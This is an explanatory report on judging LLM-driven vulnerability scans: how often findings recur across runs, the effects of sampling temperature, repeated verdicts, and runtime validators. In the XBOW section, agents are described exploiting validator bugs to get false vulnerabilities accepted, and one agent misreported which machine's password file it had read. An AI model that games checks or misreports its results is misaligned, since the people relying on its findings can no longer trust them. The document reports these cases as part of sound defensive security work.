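The firmware study by MacDonald and colleagues gives better evidence about one-off findings, because they repeated the same scan and had people check many of the results. Their system, MJOLNIR, examined about 12,500 lines of code from Caliptra, an open-source component that verifies the firmware on data-centre chips before it runs. It reported 25 distinct issues over five runs with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

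| Recurrence | Distinct issues |
|---|---|
| All five runs | 3 |
| Three or four runs | 1 |
| Two runs | 5 |
| One run | 16 |

A threshold of two would have discarded 16 of the 25 issues, or 64 percent. Yet on average, 67 percent of the issues in a run also appeared in another. Both figures can be true because a persistent issue appears in every run, while a one-off appears in only one. A developer who compares two reports may therefore think the scanner is fairly consistent and miss how many issues it reports only once.

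Caliptra's maintainers labelled all 24 findings that remained open after the first three runs, without knowing which system had produced them, and the final labels confirmed every one. The maintainers rejected between 21 and 33 percent of the findings they labelled from simpler agents that used the same model, so they were not simply approving everything they saw.

Nobody labelled the findings from the two added runs, but the published counts still set a minimum for how many one-offs were real. The first three runs, where every finding was confirmed, contained 16 of the 25 issues, so at most nine one-offs can have come from the added runs. At least seven of the 16 one-offs, or about 44 percent, must therefore be real, even if all the unlabelled ones were false.

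The true share is probably higher. The published averages imply that the added runs left about 21 findings open, about 16 of them with a working proof of concept. MacDonald and colleagues treat these tests as evidence, not proof, because the tests run on a simulation or a stand-in for the hardware and the team did not inspect every test by hand.

The count of one-offs is approximate because the study's ten-line matching rule can split one recurring bug into several one-offs or merge two one-offs into a recurring issue.

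These one-offs had also passed a sceptical AI reviewer that rejected about 71 percent of candidates, so unreviewed one-offs could be much less reliable. The reviewer may also have made some recurring bugs look like one-offs by accepting a real bug in one run and rejecting it in another, since it dismissed several known bugs in a separate test.

More runs would probably have found more issues. Chao's formula, the estimate from wildlife surveys described earlier, gives a total of

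25 + 0.8 × 16² / (2 × 5) ≈ 45

which would leave about 20 issues that none of the five runs reported. Five runs make this a rough estimate, and the matching errors affect it too. But the findings that people checked were all real, so the unseen issues are less likely to be mostly errors than those in the earlier worked example.

Requiring agreement between models would have been even more restrictive. MacDonald and colleagues compared three runs each of Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The runs produced 44 distinct issues, 36 of which came from only one model, mostly Argon. Maintainers confirmed 10 of the 12 Argon findings they sampled. Keeping only issues reported by at least two models would have reduced the list from 44 to eight.

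It is less clear how much the one-off findings mattered. Across all the systems in the study, 56 findings received labels from more than one maintainer, and pairs of labels agreed only 51 percent of the time, about what chance would produce. One reviewer gave more weight to whether an attacker could exploit a flaw on its own, while another was more willing to count a missing safeguard as a bug. Six of the 24 confirmed findings needed a second look at the code to settle such a disagreement. MacDonald and colleagues do not compare the severity of one-off and recurring issues.

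### Which rare findings become known

Cases like Heelan's show that an important finding can be rare. They can't be used to estimate how often rare findings are important, because researchers have more reason to write about a surprising report that proved true than about one that appeared once and proved false. Heelan might not have written the same post if the new report had been another false alarm. Anthropic's examples are selective in another way. Maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1 percent of the potential vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found, so Carlini and colleagues could not give details of the rest. They chose three they considered particularly interesting from those they could discuss.

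If Heelan's ratio of 1 to 50 also holds for reports that appeared only once, one picked at random would have about a 2 percent chance of describing a real flaw. In MJOLNIR's output, the chance would be at least 44 percent. The two searches used different models and code, but much of the gap probably comes from MJOLNIR's review, which removed most candidates before anyone counted recurrence.

How often a serious flaw recurs across runs also depends on how much the code has been audited. Carlini and colleagues note that repeated audits of major open-source projects have already removed almost all of the trivial bugs. The serious flaws that remain, like the vulnerabilities that had gone unnoticed in Pillow, tend to have a low detection probability. New code has not been audited this way, and its serious flaws can be easy to find, as the SQL injections in Snyk's small web applications were. A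 serious flaw is therefore more likely to appear in only one run if it is in a mature operating system than if it is in an application written last week.

### Are severe problems easier to find?

Usability researchers have debated a similar question since the 1990s. In a usability test, evaluators record the problems participants run into while trying to complete tasks with a product. The number of participants who encounter a problem is similar to the number of runs that produce a finding. If severe problems affect more participants, a small test will catch most of them, but if severity and frequency are unrelated, it will miss severe and trivial problems at the same rate.

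The usability research company MeasuringU traces the dispute to studies published in 1990 and 1992, in which Robert Virzi found a correlation of 0.46 between a problem's severity and its frequency. Nearly all the problems rated highly severe appeared within the first five participants. In 1994, Jim Lewis tried to replicate this with 15 people using office software and found a correlation of only 0.06. He recommended treating severity and frequency as independent.

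Law and Hvannberg's *Analysis of Combinatorial User Effect in International Usability Tests* (2004) reports mixed data, though it is usually cited in support of Lewis. Seventeen people in four countries tested a website for sharing teaching materials, and the evaluators identified 88 problems. The average participant encountered 21 percent of the severe problems, 13 percent of the moderate ones and 10 percent of the minor ones. Only 5 of the 23 severe problems affected a single participant, compared with 36 of the 65 others.

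Law and Hvannberg describe the overall correlation, 0.096, as not significant, although the *p*-value they print, 0.03, would normally count as significant. Either way, the correlation is too weak to justify ignoring one-off findings. Ignoring them would have removed 22 percent of the severe problems. They estimate that a test with five participants would have found only 68 percent of the severe problems.

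A problem can also look rare because only one kind of user encounters it. One severe problem in their test was that the site accepted forgotten-password requests with invalid usernames. One of the three English-speaking participants noticed this, a rate of 33 percent, but the rate across all 17 participants was 6 percent. Pooling different AI models can have the same effect. The OpenBSD flaw turned up in three of Vidoc's six runs, but one model found it every time and the other never did.

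MeasuringU later examined nine of its own tests, each with 5 to 20 participants. The correlations between severity and frequency ranged from −0.39 to 0.47, with an average of 0.056. Inconsistent severity ratings may have weakened the relationship. When evaluators in one study rated the same problems again two days later, their two sets of ratings correlated at only about 0.5. But correcting for this inconsistency alone would raise the average to just 0.08.

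Knowing how often a problem occurred may also have influenced the severity ratings. The raters worked in the same laboratory, and in every study one of them had run the test. For the study with the highest correlation, 0.47, MeasuringU asked an outside expert to rate the same 29 problems from their descriptions. The correlation fell to 0.21, which was not statistically significant. MeasuringU suggests that a trivial problem can seem more critical just because many people run into it. A security reviewer who sees "reported in 9 of 10 runs" beside a finding could make the same mistake, so it may be better to rate severity before looking at recurrence.

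Experts may not agree on which problems are severe. In *The evaluator effect in usability studies*, Jacobsen, Hertzum and John had four evaluators watch the same four recorded test sessions. Together the evaluators identified 93 problems. All four noticed 20 percent of these, while 46 percent were each noticed by only one evaluator. When each evaluator listed the ten most severe problems, no problem appeared on all four lists, and more than half of those chosen appeared on only one.

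These studies concern problems that people actually had, so they can't show whether a one-off claim from a language model is true. At most, they suggest that if a rare finding is real, its rarity is weak evidence of how severe it is. Frequency also means something different in a usability test, where a problem that affects half the participants will probably affect many customers and is therefore more important to fix. The number of runs that report a vulnerability doesn't show how many people it could harm, although it may indicate how easily an attacker with the same model could find it.

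## How do temperature and other sampling settings change what recurrence means?

A finding's recurrence depends on how the software draws tokens, as well as on the model and the code. The model gives each possible next token *k* a score *l*ₖ, and the software turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

*p*(*k*) = e^(*l*ₖ/*T*) / Σⱼ e^(*l*ⱼ/*T*)

where *T* is the temperature. A low temperature widens the gaps between the scores, and a high one narrows them.

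Suppose a model is choosing between three verdicts on a function: "safe" with a score of 2, "path traversal" with 1 and "SQL injection" with 0. For simplicity, each verdict is a single token.

| Temperature | Safe | Path traversal | SQL injection | SQL injection appears at least twice in eight runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.7% |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 16% |
| 1.5 | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 34% |

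The SQL injection report would pass a two-vote threshold about once in 150 attempts at the lowest temperature and once in three at the highest. The model, its scores and the code are the same in every row. The formula doesn't depend on whether a report is true, so a higher temperature makes an unlikely report more frequent either way.

Temperature also changes how strongly a report's appearance in a run counts as evidence. The path traversal scores 1 higher than the SQL injection, so it is e^(1/*T*) times as likely to be reported in a run, which is 7.4 times as likely at a temperature of 0.5 but only 1.9 times at 1.5. These ratios favour the true report if only the path traversal is real, and the false report if only the SQL injection is. A low temperature therefore strengthens the model's existing preference, whether or not it is correct.

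As the temperature approaches zero, the option with the highest score appears in every run, so any finding that appears at all has perfect recurrence, whether or not it is true. At very high temperatures, each of the three options has a probability close to one third, so recurrence can't separate true findings from false ones there either. A count such as "five runs out of eight" therefore means little unless the sampling settings are also known.

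Two other common settings remove unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k keeps only the *k* most likely tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. In the example, with a temperature of 1 and top-p at 0.9, the probabilities of the first two options add up to 0.91, so the software would never draw the SQL injection report, however many times the reviewer ran it.

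Differences in settings can also make comparisons between models misleading. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), a study of 400 simulated attacks, Claude ran at a higher temperature than the other models. This inflated the measures of how much its strategies varied, so they could not show whether Claude would be less consistent at the same temperature.

### Why outputs differ at temperature zero

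Identical requests often produce different text even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) attributes this mainly to the way servers group requests.

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of a calculation can change its result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost when the computer rounds the first sum, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. The number of other people using the service can therefore shift a token's score slightly, which can change the token the software picks when two are almost tied.

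Thinking Machines asked a Qwen model to describe the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero, and got 80 different texts. All of them matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the company changed the software so that batch size no longer affected the order in which numbers were added, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a separate speed test, the change increased the running time from 26 to 42 seconds. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), which describes a similar mode for another serving program, identifies the reuse of cached calculations as another cause of varying output.

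Answers can differ in wording without disagreeing in substance. For example, one run might place an event in Queens and another in New York City, and both could be right because Queens is part of New York City. In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 produced 6 to 11 versions of the same code per experiment at temperature zero. All were correct, and they differed only in details such as variable names and comments.

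### Agents and reasoning models

Setting the temperature to zero does little to make agents repeatable. In tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, it delayed the first difference between two runs of one agent from a median of token 5 to token 56, which is still very early in the run. For all six combinations of model and agent software, the success rates of whole runs varied at least as much at temperature zero as at the recommended settings. The largest gain from repeated attempts also came at temperature zero, where one agent solved 35.4 percent of the tasks in a single attempt and about 60 percent at least once in five attempts.

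Setting the temperature to zero can also make an agent worse. With the same agent software, the model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4 percent of the tasks at a temperature of 1 and 20.4 percent at zero. Another model, Devstral-2, did about equally well at 0.2 and zero.

*Agentic Security* reports that two customers of a penetration-testing tool repeated a scan of unchanged code and got different numbers of findings. It recommends taking decisions away from the model, for example by having ordinary code choose the next tool, and treats a lower temperature as a secondary measure. It argues for this order because the number of decisions, *L*, is the exponent in its bound, κ^*L*, where κ is the chance that a decision is the same in both runs. But with κ at 0.99 and *L* at 500, halving either the number of decisions or each decision's chance of differing raises the bound from 0.7 to about 8 percent.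 The recommendation is therefore sound only if removing decisions is easier than making each one more predictable. That is plausible for an agent, because tools and servers can introduce differences that temperature does not control.

Many users of current reasoning models can't set the temperature. A thread on OpenAI's forum, *GPT-5 models*, quotes an error message showing that a GPT-5 model accepts only a temperature of 1. Another thread, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, indicates that GPT-5.2 accepts a temperature setting when its reasoning is off. OpenRouter, which gives access to many companies' models, says that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores temperature, top-p and top-k.

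OpenAI's main setting for GPT-6.2 Astra is reasoning effort, which guides how much the model thinks before answering. Effort affects how much work the model does in a run as well as how random its output is, so it is not a substitute for temperature. In Snyk's repeated scans, raising Sonnet 4.6's effort from medium to high barely changed how informative recurrence was, while switching models changed it a great deal.

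Output can vary between runs even when the temperature is fixed. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), GPT-5 wrote tests for 43 requirements in each of three runs. Its overall success rate stayed close to 96 percent, but the number of valid tests changed between runs for ten of the requirements.

### Does temperature change how often a model is right?

Lowering the temperature makes a model's answers agree more across runs, but most studies find that it improves accuracy little or not at all. *LLM4Trust* (2026) had several models repeat a reasoning task five times at each of several temperatures. The models gave more consistent answers across repeats at lower temperatures, but there was no clear correlation between temperature and accuracy, so the greater agreement was not a sign of more correct answers.

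In *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, Renze and Guven (2024) gave multiple-choice questions to nine models, which are now old. They found no statistically significant overall change in accuracy between temperatures of 0 and 1, although the wording varied more as the temperature rose. Above 1, GPT-3.5's text quickly became incoherent, and its accuracy fell to zero at about 1.6.

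Newer studies of fault-finding have similar results. In *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026), GPT-5.4 looked for quality problems in software requirements at five temperatures from 0 to 1. Its median precision stayed between 32 and 34 percent, and it missed 50 to 80 percent of the problems at both temperature 0 and temperature 1. *PentestEval* (2025) scored models on several stages of penetration testing at temperatures from 0.2 to 1. No average score changed by more than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

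There are exceptions. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026), accuracy fell in every condition as the temperature rose, but the probability a model had assigned to its answer better separated right answers from wrong ones at higher temperatures. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware. Temperature zero gave the best overall accuracy in 60 percent of them, but most models invented fewer answers at some higher temperature. The differences between temperatures were generally small compared with those between models.

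Average accuracy can also hide changes on individual questions. Renze and Guven found that, on two of their exams, accuracy on single problems changed significantly with temperature while the average stayed about the same. A reviewer who cares about one particular bug needs to know about changes on single problems.

### Choosing and mixing temperatures

In *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025) gave four small Qwen models up to 1,024 attempts per question at each of 12 temperatures, plus one attempt at temperature zero. They counted a question as solved if at least one attempt was correct, much as a union of runs counts a bug as found if any run reports it. Average accuracy was nearly the same at every temperature, but the models solved a somewhat different set of hard questions at each one. Combining all the temperatures raised the share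 solved by an average of 7.3 percentage points over a single temperature.

The combined runs also used about 12 times as many attempts. To check whether this explained the gain, Wu and colleagues gave one model 13,312 attempts at each problem in a mathematics competition, all at a single temperature. The extra attempts produced some additional correct answers, but an automatic check of the reasoning classified them as lucky guesses. Spreading the attempts across temperatures solved two more of the 30 problems.

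Some problems may appear easier to solve at one temperature only by chance. In the case study, the model solved a problem in 2 of 1,024 attempts at a temperature of 0.7 and in none at 0.9. If the true success rate were 2 in 1,024 at both temperatures, the chance of seeing no successes at 0.9 would be about 14 percent.

A larger study suggests that mixing temperatures helps less than this. In *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) typically drew 1,500 answers per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. Almost every question followed one of two patterns. Either the model was right at temperature zero and became less reliable as the temperature rose, or it was wrong at zero, improved up to some best temperature and then got worse. If bug reports behave the same way, runs at temperature zero will miss some real bugs that the model can find at higher temperatures.

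The best possible mix of temperatures beat each fixed temperature by about 10 percent for at least some numbers of attempts. Much of this advantage disappeared when Orly and colleagues chose a single temperature to suit the number of attempts. They explain this with an example of two hard questions that have different best temperatures. Splitting *K* attempts between those temperatures gives each question only *K*/2 attempts at its best one. If success rates are low and each question is almost unsolvable at the other's best temperature, splitting beats using a single temperature in between only if the success rate at the best temperature is more than twice the rate at the in-between one.

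For example, suppose one bug has a 4 percent chance of appearing in a run at a temperature of 0.4, another has the same chance at 1.0, and neither appears at the other's temperature. With four runs at each temperature, each bug has a 15 percent chance of appearing at least once. If each bug has a 3 percent chance of appearing in a run at 0.7, that rises to 22 percent with eight runs there.

Orly and colleagues also show that temperature matters most for questions that need about as many attempts as the user can make, because models solve much easier questions at almost any sensible temperature and much harder ones at none. With eight runs, temperature would most affect the detection of bugs that each run has about a 12 percent chance of finding.

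The best temperature also depends on how the user combines the runs. Du, Yang and Welleck (2025), in *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference*, found that majority voting worked better at low temperatures when there were few samples and at higher temperatures when there were many. *CarBoN* (2025), which picks the best of many samples, reports the same trend and also finds that harder problems need higher temperatures.

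Du and colleagues' method for choosing a temperature works without an answer key, so it would suit an audit. It measures the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities at increasing temperatures and finds the point where the logarithm of the entropy starts to curve upward, a sign that quality is about to collapse. The method uses that temperature for a vote, but adds 0.1 when a scorer will pick the best sample, because then only one sample has to be right. By the same reasoning, a reviewer who plans to check every finding in the union could use a slightly higher temperature than one who plans to vote. But these studies measure how often models succeed, not how quickly false bug reports accumulate as the temperature rises.

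### Redrawing a finding and testing it

Rerunning a model on the same input only samples its output again. Changing the temperature also only resamples the output, giving unlikely tokens more or less weight while leaving the evidence and the question the same. To test whether a finding is robust, a reviewer has to change something that might have caused the finding.

| What changes | What a recurring finding has survived | Errors that can still recur |
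|---|---|---|
| Only the random draw | Chance differences in what the model writes | Any error the model makes readily |
| Temperature | The same, with different odds | Any error the model makes readily |
| Order of the input | A change in what the model reads first | Misreadings that don't depend on order |
| Wording of the prompt | A change in what the prompt suggests | Errors caused by the code or the model's training |
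| Model | A change in training | Errors that the models share |

Shuffling the input, as Cursor did for Bugbot, is the mildest of these tests. It could expose a claim that the model makes only because one change happens to follow another in the input, but it doesn't provide missing information, such as the contents of an absent file or what a helper function does.

Rewording a question can reveal weaknesses that repeated sampling of the original misses. *Toward Automated Robustness Evaluation of Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared altered versions of math questions with an equal number of repeated attempts at the originals. Models failed more often on the altered versions, and the failures usually persisted across five more runs of those versions. An ordinary paraphrase would probably have less effect, because the paper's method searches for versions that cause failures.

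Prompt wording also affects how much repeated answers vary. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Based Code Clone Detection* (2025) had models judge whether two pieces of code do the same thing, and submitted each prompt five times. Inconsistency reached 80 percent with one prompt, while o3-mini was consistent with every prompt. The study suggests that answers vary most when a case is close to the model's boundary between yes and no. A stable answer may therefore show only that the case is far from that boundary, which could be in the wrong place.

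A real finding can fail a robustness test. Neef and colleagues used five prompts, from the two words "Find vuln." to a detailed four-step procedure. MiniMax M2.5 did best with a simple general prompt and worst with the detailed one that named the type of vulnerability. The leading commercial models were better than the self-hosted ones at finding the SQL injection in one plug-in, but worse at finding the flaw in another that let attackers run their own code. Requiring a finding to recur with every prompt and model would have excluded real vulnerabilities.

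Each new prompt also brings a new random draw, so a single run per prompt can't show whether the prompt or the draw changed the result. *Representation Matters* (2026), which gave a model the same code in different formats, acknowledges this limit because it made only one query per format.

Running each prompt several times helps separate the effect of wording from the effect of chance. Suppose a reviewer runs five prompts three times each, and two findings each appear in 6 of the 15 runs, so a plain count can't distinguish them. The first appears in all three runs of two prompts and never with the others, while the second appears once or twice with most of the prompts. The first clearly depends on the wording. If the two prompts that produce it both name SQL injection, that mention may have helped the model find a real flaw or led it to report one that doesn't exist. The second finding seems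 to depend more on chance than on the prompt.

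## How does counting repetitions compare with checking each finding?

A reviewer checking a reported path traversal vulnerability can repeat the whole audit ten times and count how many reports mention it, or give that one claim to ten fresh runs and ask each whether it is true. Only the second method produces explicit judgments against the claim, since omitting a vulnerability from a report is not the same as rejecting it.

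Verdicts on existing findings are also cheap. In the Pillow experiment, *The History Is the Detector* gives an average cost of $161 for one gpt-5-mini scan, or about two cents for each of the 8,115 places judged. Nine more full scans would cost about $1,450. Asking nine more times about only the 134 locations that an average scan reported would cost about $24, if those locations cost no more than average to judge. However, this method can't find anything new.

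### Repeated verdicts

Repeated verdicts have the same weakness as repeated mentions, because a model can make the same mistake every time. Suppose a model answers "yes" to 90 percent of true findings and 30 percent of false ones. If its answers were independent, seven yeses and one no would multiply the odds that a finding is true by about 312. But the 30 percent may be an average of different rates, with the model answering "yes" 90 percent of the time for one false finding in five and 15 percent of the time for the rest. Seven yeses and one no would then multiply the odds by only five, and asking more often would not raise that figure.

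Verdicts that change between runs can at least serve as a warning. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) ran 26 prompts through its vulnerability-detection pipelines ten times each. On average, 81 percent of a prompt's runs gave the most common verdict for that prompt, but only about 8 of the 26 prompts received the same verdict all ten times.

Klieber, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLMs to Adjudicate Static-Analysis Alerts with Error Reduction Techniques*, used such disagreements to catch mistakes when models judged whether alerts from static analysers were real bugs or false alarms. Their consistency check runs the model several times on the same alert and tests whether the verdicts agree. A second method also runs the model several times, then has it evaluate the reasoning from each run and choose a verdict, much as AggLM does with mathematical solutions.

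A consistency check, unlike a majority vote, can leave a case undecided. Suppose three runs each have a 10 percent chance of misjudging an alert. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong 2.8 percent of the time. Accepting only unanimous verdicts reduces the errors to 0.1 percent of alerts but leaves 27 percent undecided. If the three runs always make the same mistakes, no alert is left undecided and 10 percent of the verdicts are wrong.

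Klieber and colleagues tested three OpenAI models (o4-mini, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b) on three sets of programs (Juliet, SV-COMP and FormAI). With these methods, the models flagged at least 98 percent of the real bugs and dismissed at least 94.8 percent of the false alarms in every set. The consistency check alone was enough on Juliet and SV-COMP, while the FormAI result used both methods.

These figures limit how many false alarms can have been left undecided, but not how many real bugs. Klieber and colleagues count a real bug as caught if the tool flags it for repair or manual attention, so the 98 percent caught can include any number of disputed bugs sent to a person. A false alarm counts as a success only if the tool dismisses it, so at most 5.2 percent of the false alarms can have been undecided.

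The flagged list is more useful when more of the alerts are real bugs. At these rates, if 200 of 1,000 alerts are real, the tool flags 196 real bugs and about 42 false alarms, so 82 percent of the list is real. If only 10 of the 1,000 are real, it flags about 10 real bugs and 51 false alarms, and the share falls to 16 percent.

The Juliet results may overstate what the models can do with new code. Klieber and colleagues had sanitised the test cases, but o4-mini could often reconstruct which original case each came from, so it may have seen the answers in training. They therefore rely mainly on the FormAI results, which they scored against their own unpublished labels. In a few cases, the model's explanation convinced them that their own label was wrong, which a count of verdicts without explanations could not have done.

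Asking a model to review its own answer in the same conversation can make the answer worse. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) tested this with a model that had to escalate or dismiss alerts about possible attacks. One self-review method changed 79 escalations into dismissals, and the number of attacks correctly escalated fell from 121 to 67, so at least 54 of those changes were mistakes. Another method changed 73 dismissals into escalations and raised false alarms from 8 to 65.

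### Reasons that software can check

A reviewer can use ordinary software to check the facts behind a finding instead of asking for another opinion. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *VulnSAGE*, built a system that does this for static-analysis alerts on C and C++ code. One alert warned that the web server nginx might copy too much text into a 2,048-byte buffer. The text comes from a table whose longest entry is six bytes, so it cannot overflow the buffer.

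The model has to cite the relationships in the code that its conclusion depends on, such as where the length of the copied text comes from. Program analysis then checks whether those relationships exist. If they don't, the interpretation can't support a verdict, and an alert with no supported interpretation stays "uncertain". On 187 labelled alerts, the system rejected 89 of 97 false alarms and kept 85 of 90 real defects. It reached a decision on at least 96 percent of the alerts in each of the four sets. When Chen and colleagues switched off the check on one set, the system accepted 14 false alarms as real, up from 4.

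The software checks the cited relationships, but the model still decides what they mean. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) instead uses the model to reconstruct context that a static analyser lacks, then leaves the final decision to the analyser. In tests on Android kernel drivers, methods that let the model decide often removed more false alarms, but they also removed confirmed bugs with every model tested. Letting the model make the final decision after the analysis removed no more false alarms and lost some confirmed bugs.

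### Running the program

A proof of concept tests a finding by trying to trigger the reported fault in a running program. Success is strong evidence that the finding is true, but failure may be only weak evidence against it. Suppose an agent can build a working proof of concept for 30 percent of real bugs and appears to do so for 0.1 percent of false findings. A success then multiplies the odds that a finding is true by 300, which raises odds of 1 to 100 to 3 to 1. A failure multiplies the same starting odds by about 0.7, which lowers them to about 1 to 143.

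Klieber and colleagues had a model write programs to trigger the flaws described in their alerts. A validity check rejected every program written for a false alarm, so they treat a program that passes as strong evidence of a real flaw.

IBM's scanner tests findings on a larger scale. An agent builds the target program in an isolated environment. For each finding, an agent then tries to construct an input that reaches the reported operation and looks for a visible sign of the fault, such as a crash or a report from a memory-error detector. The system restores the environment before it tests the next finding. The scanner reported 2,933 distinct findings across 14 projects, and 2,125 of them went through this process.

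| Result | Findings | Share of those examined |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime evidence of the reported behaviour | 644 | 30% |
| Rejected as not a bug or not exploitable | 1,099 | 52% |
| An argument that an attacker could reach the code, but no runtime evidence | 382 | 18% |

Runtime evidence of a fault doesn't always mean that an attacker could exploit it. Of the 644 findings, 224 had a live proof of concept, and 62 met IBM's strictest standard for a confirmed exploit. Some findings were also rejected without a test, because the stage begins with a model judging the findings again.

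The other 808 findings had not been tested, 704 of them in FreeBSD. IBM lists them as a backlog so that nobody mistakes an untested finding for a refuted one. The scanner counts each finding once, however many configurations reported it, so the results don't show whether recurring findings passed more often.

### Validators that replay the evidence

An agent's report that its test succeeded may also be false. In a 2025 talk, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a researcher at the security company XBOW, described an agent that reported reading a password file from the server it was attacking. Because of a misplaced quotation mark, it had instead read the password file on its own machine.

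In *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, Dolan-Gavitt argued that a model's own judgment of a finding is not enough either, because real vulnerabilities are so rare that even an accurate model would raise mostly false alarms.

XBOW's agents therefore have to supply evidence that ordinary code can check without using a model. Some of the checks work as follows:

- **Reading files.** XBOW plants a long random string in a file that outsiders should not be able to read. An agent that returns the string must have found a way in, since it could hardly have guessed it.
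- **SQL injection.** The agent supplies two web requests, one that should make the database wait one second and one that should make it wait five. The validator sends both and measures the difference.
- **Cross-site scripting.** In this attack, a web page runs an attacker's script in a visitor's browser. The agent supplies a link, and the validator opens it in an automated browser to see whether the script displays its message on the right site.

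With checks like these, one success is enough to confirm a finding. XBOW attacked each of its target applications 100 times for each of several types of vulnerability. If one attempt returns the planted string, failures in the other 99 are not evidence against the vulnerability. By the time of the talk, the company had reported 174 vulnerabilities and had about 650 more waiting to be reported.

Validators can have bugs, and agents exploited some of XBOW's. One validator did not check what kind of link it had received, so an agent submitted a link that contained the script itself, which ran without any flaw in the target site. Another accepted a message in the browser's log as proof, and an agent produced that message without a real vulnerability.

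A stricter validator accepts fewer false reports but misses more real vulnerabilities. XBOW could accept a request that returns the server's password file as proof that an attacker can read files, though that would let more false reports through. It could instead require a script that returns any file by name, but an agent that has found a real flaw may fail to write one. Bugbot, by contrast, uses a model as its validator.

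### Real faults that checks reject

MJOLNIR's one-off findings included many real bugs. To measure how often their checks discarded real bugs, MacDonald and colleagues ran MJOLNIR on a version of Caliptra's core firmware with 34 known security bugs. All 34 were fixed after the published training cutoffs of the two Gemini models they used.

| | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Known bugs found by the auditing agents | 18 | 19 |
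| Closed by the AI reviewer | 8 | 2 |
| Still open at the end | 10 | 17 |

With Flash, the first review closed seven known bugs before MJOLNIR had tried to reproduce them. Maintainers had fixed four of them without a public advisory, and the other three were missing safeguards. The final review closed one more, which had a published advisory. With Argon, the reviewer closed two known bugs, both failures to erase secrets from memory, because the firmware gives an attacker no direct way to read that memory. Each model scanned the code only once, so the difference between them may be partly due to chance.

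The reviewer's instructions probably contributed to these errors. They tell it to be sceptical by default and to assume that any code it can't locate is safe. This removes speculative reports, but also real bugs that depend on unsafe code elsewhere.

A strict reviewer can have high precision and still be a poor filter. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, the review closed 97 percent of the findings it received on Caliptra's runtime firmware, and maintainers confirmed all three that remained after three runs. With Argon, the review closed only 47 percent and left about 23 findings open per run. Most of those that maintainers sampled were real.

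Attempting a proof of concept can reveal a reviewer's mistake. On another part of Caliptra, an attempt exposed a guard in the code that the review had overlooked, and MJOLNIR closed the false report. But a test can also mislead, and maintainers rejected one finding because the real hardware blocks an access that had worked against a software stand-in.

Some real faults can't be demonstrated with a proof of concept in the available environment. MacDonald and colleagues list faults that depend on hardware registers, the behaviour of a complete chip or physical interference with its circuits. Their tests run on a development computer, so they can never confirm that a defence against physical interference is missing. MJOLNIR leaves such findings open. This proved sensible in its scans of two other projects, where maintainers confirmed three of the four findings that had no working proof of concept.

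Other faults produce no crash or error. A program with a path traversal works normally while it returns the wrong file, so the test has to specify which files are private. Dolan-Gavitt names insecure direct object references (the vulnerabilities in Semgrep's experiment) and flaws in an application's business rules as especially hard to validate automatically. Whether one user may read another's record depends on what the developers intended. Some home storage servers deliberately let their users read every file, so an agent can retrieve a planted string without finding a fault. For some of these flaws, a person can plant strings where only certain users should see them. XBOW used this method to find a way around the access rules of Redmine, a project-management system.

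### Which findings to check

Since checking costs money and cannot settle every case, a reviewer has to choose which findings to examine. Checking is worthwhile if

*p* × *H* > *c*

where *p* is the probability that the finding is true, *H* is the harm that the team would avoid by discovering and fixing it, and *c* is the cost of the check. *H* is usually less than the worst possible damage, because an attacker might never find the fault.

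Du, Feng and colleagues (2026) give some idea of *c*. They studied 433 alarms at the technology company Tencent, 328 of which were false. Manual inspection took 10 to 20 minutes per alarm, and a model's verdict cost between $0.0011 and $0.12. If a reviewer's time costs $90 an hour, a 20-minute inspection costs $30. The table applies the rule to four invented findings from ten runs.

| Finding | Recurrence | *p* | *H* | *p* × *H* |
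|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone can change another user's password | 6 | 15% | $200,000 | $30,000 |
| Anyone can read the server's private keys | 1 | 3% | $200,000 | $6,000 |
| An error page reveals the software version | 9 | 70% | $500 | $350 |
| A settings page reveals the server's time zone | 1 | 3% | $500 | $15 |

The first three findings justify a $30 inspection. The fourth doesn't, but it would justify a 12-cent verdict from a model. The private-key finding ranks above the error-page finding even though it appeared in one run instead of nine. More repetition could not reverse that order, because fixing the error page would avoid only $500 of harm even if the finding were certain to be true.

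When time is short, the reviewer should rank findings by expected benefit per dollar of checking. The private-key finding would then rank below the error-page finding only if it cost more than 17 times as much to check. It could cost that much if the check took several days of work on special hardware, but it would still be worth checking if the check cost less than $6,000.

A team should not dismiss a severe finding on the basis of a cheap check alone. Suppose a model screens the private-key finding first and dismisses real faults as often as MJOLNIR's reviewer did with Flash, in 8 of 18 cases. If nobody rechecks a dismissed finding, the team loses about $2,700 of the expected benefit to save at most $30 of a reviewer's time. Even at Argon's rate of 2 in 19, the expected loss is about $630. For the time-zone finding, the expected loss from the same screening would be less than $7.

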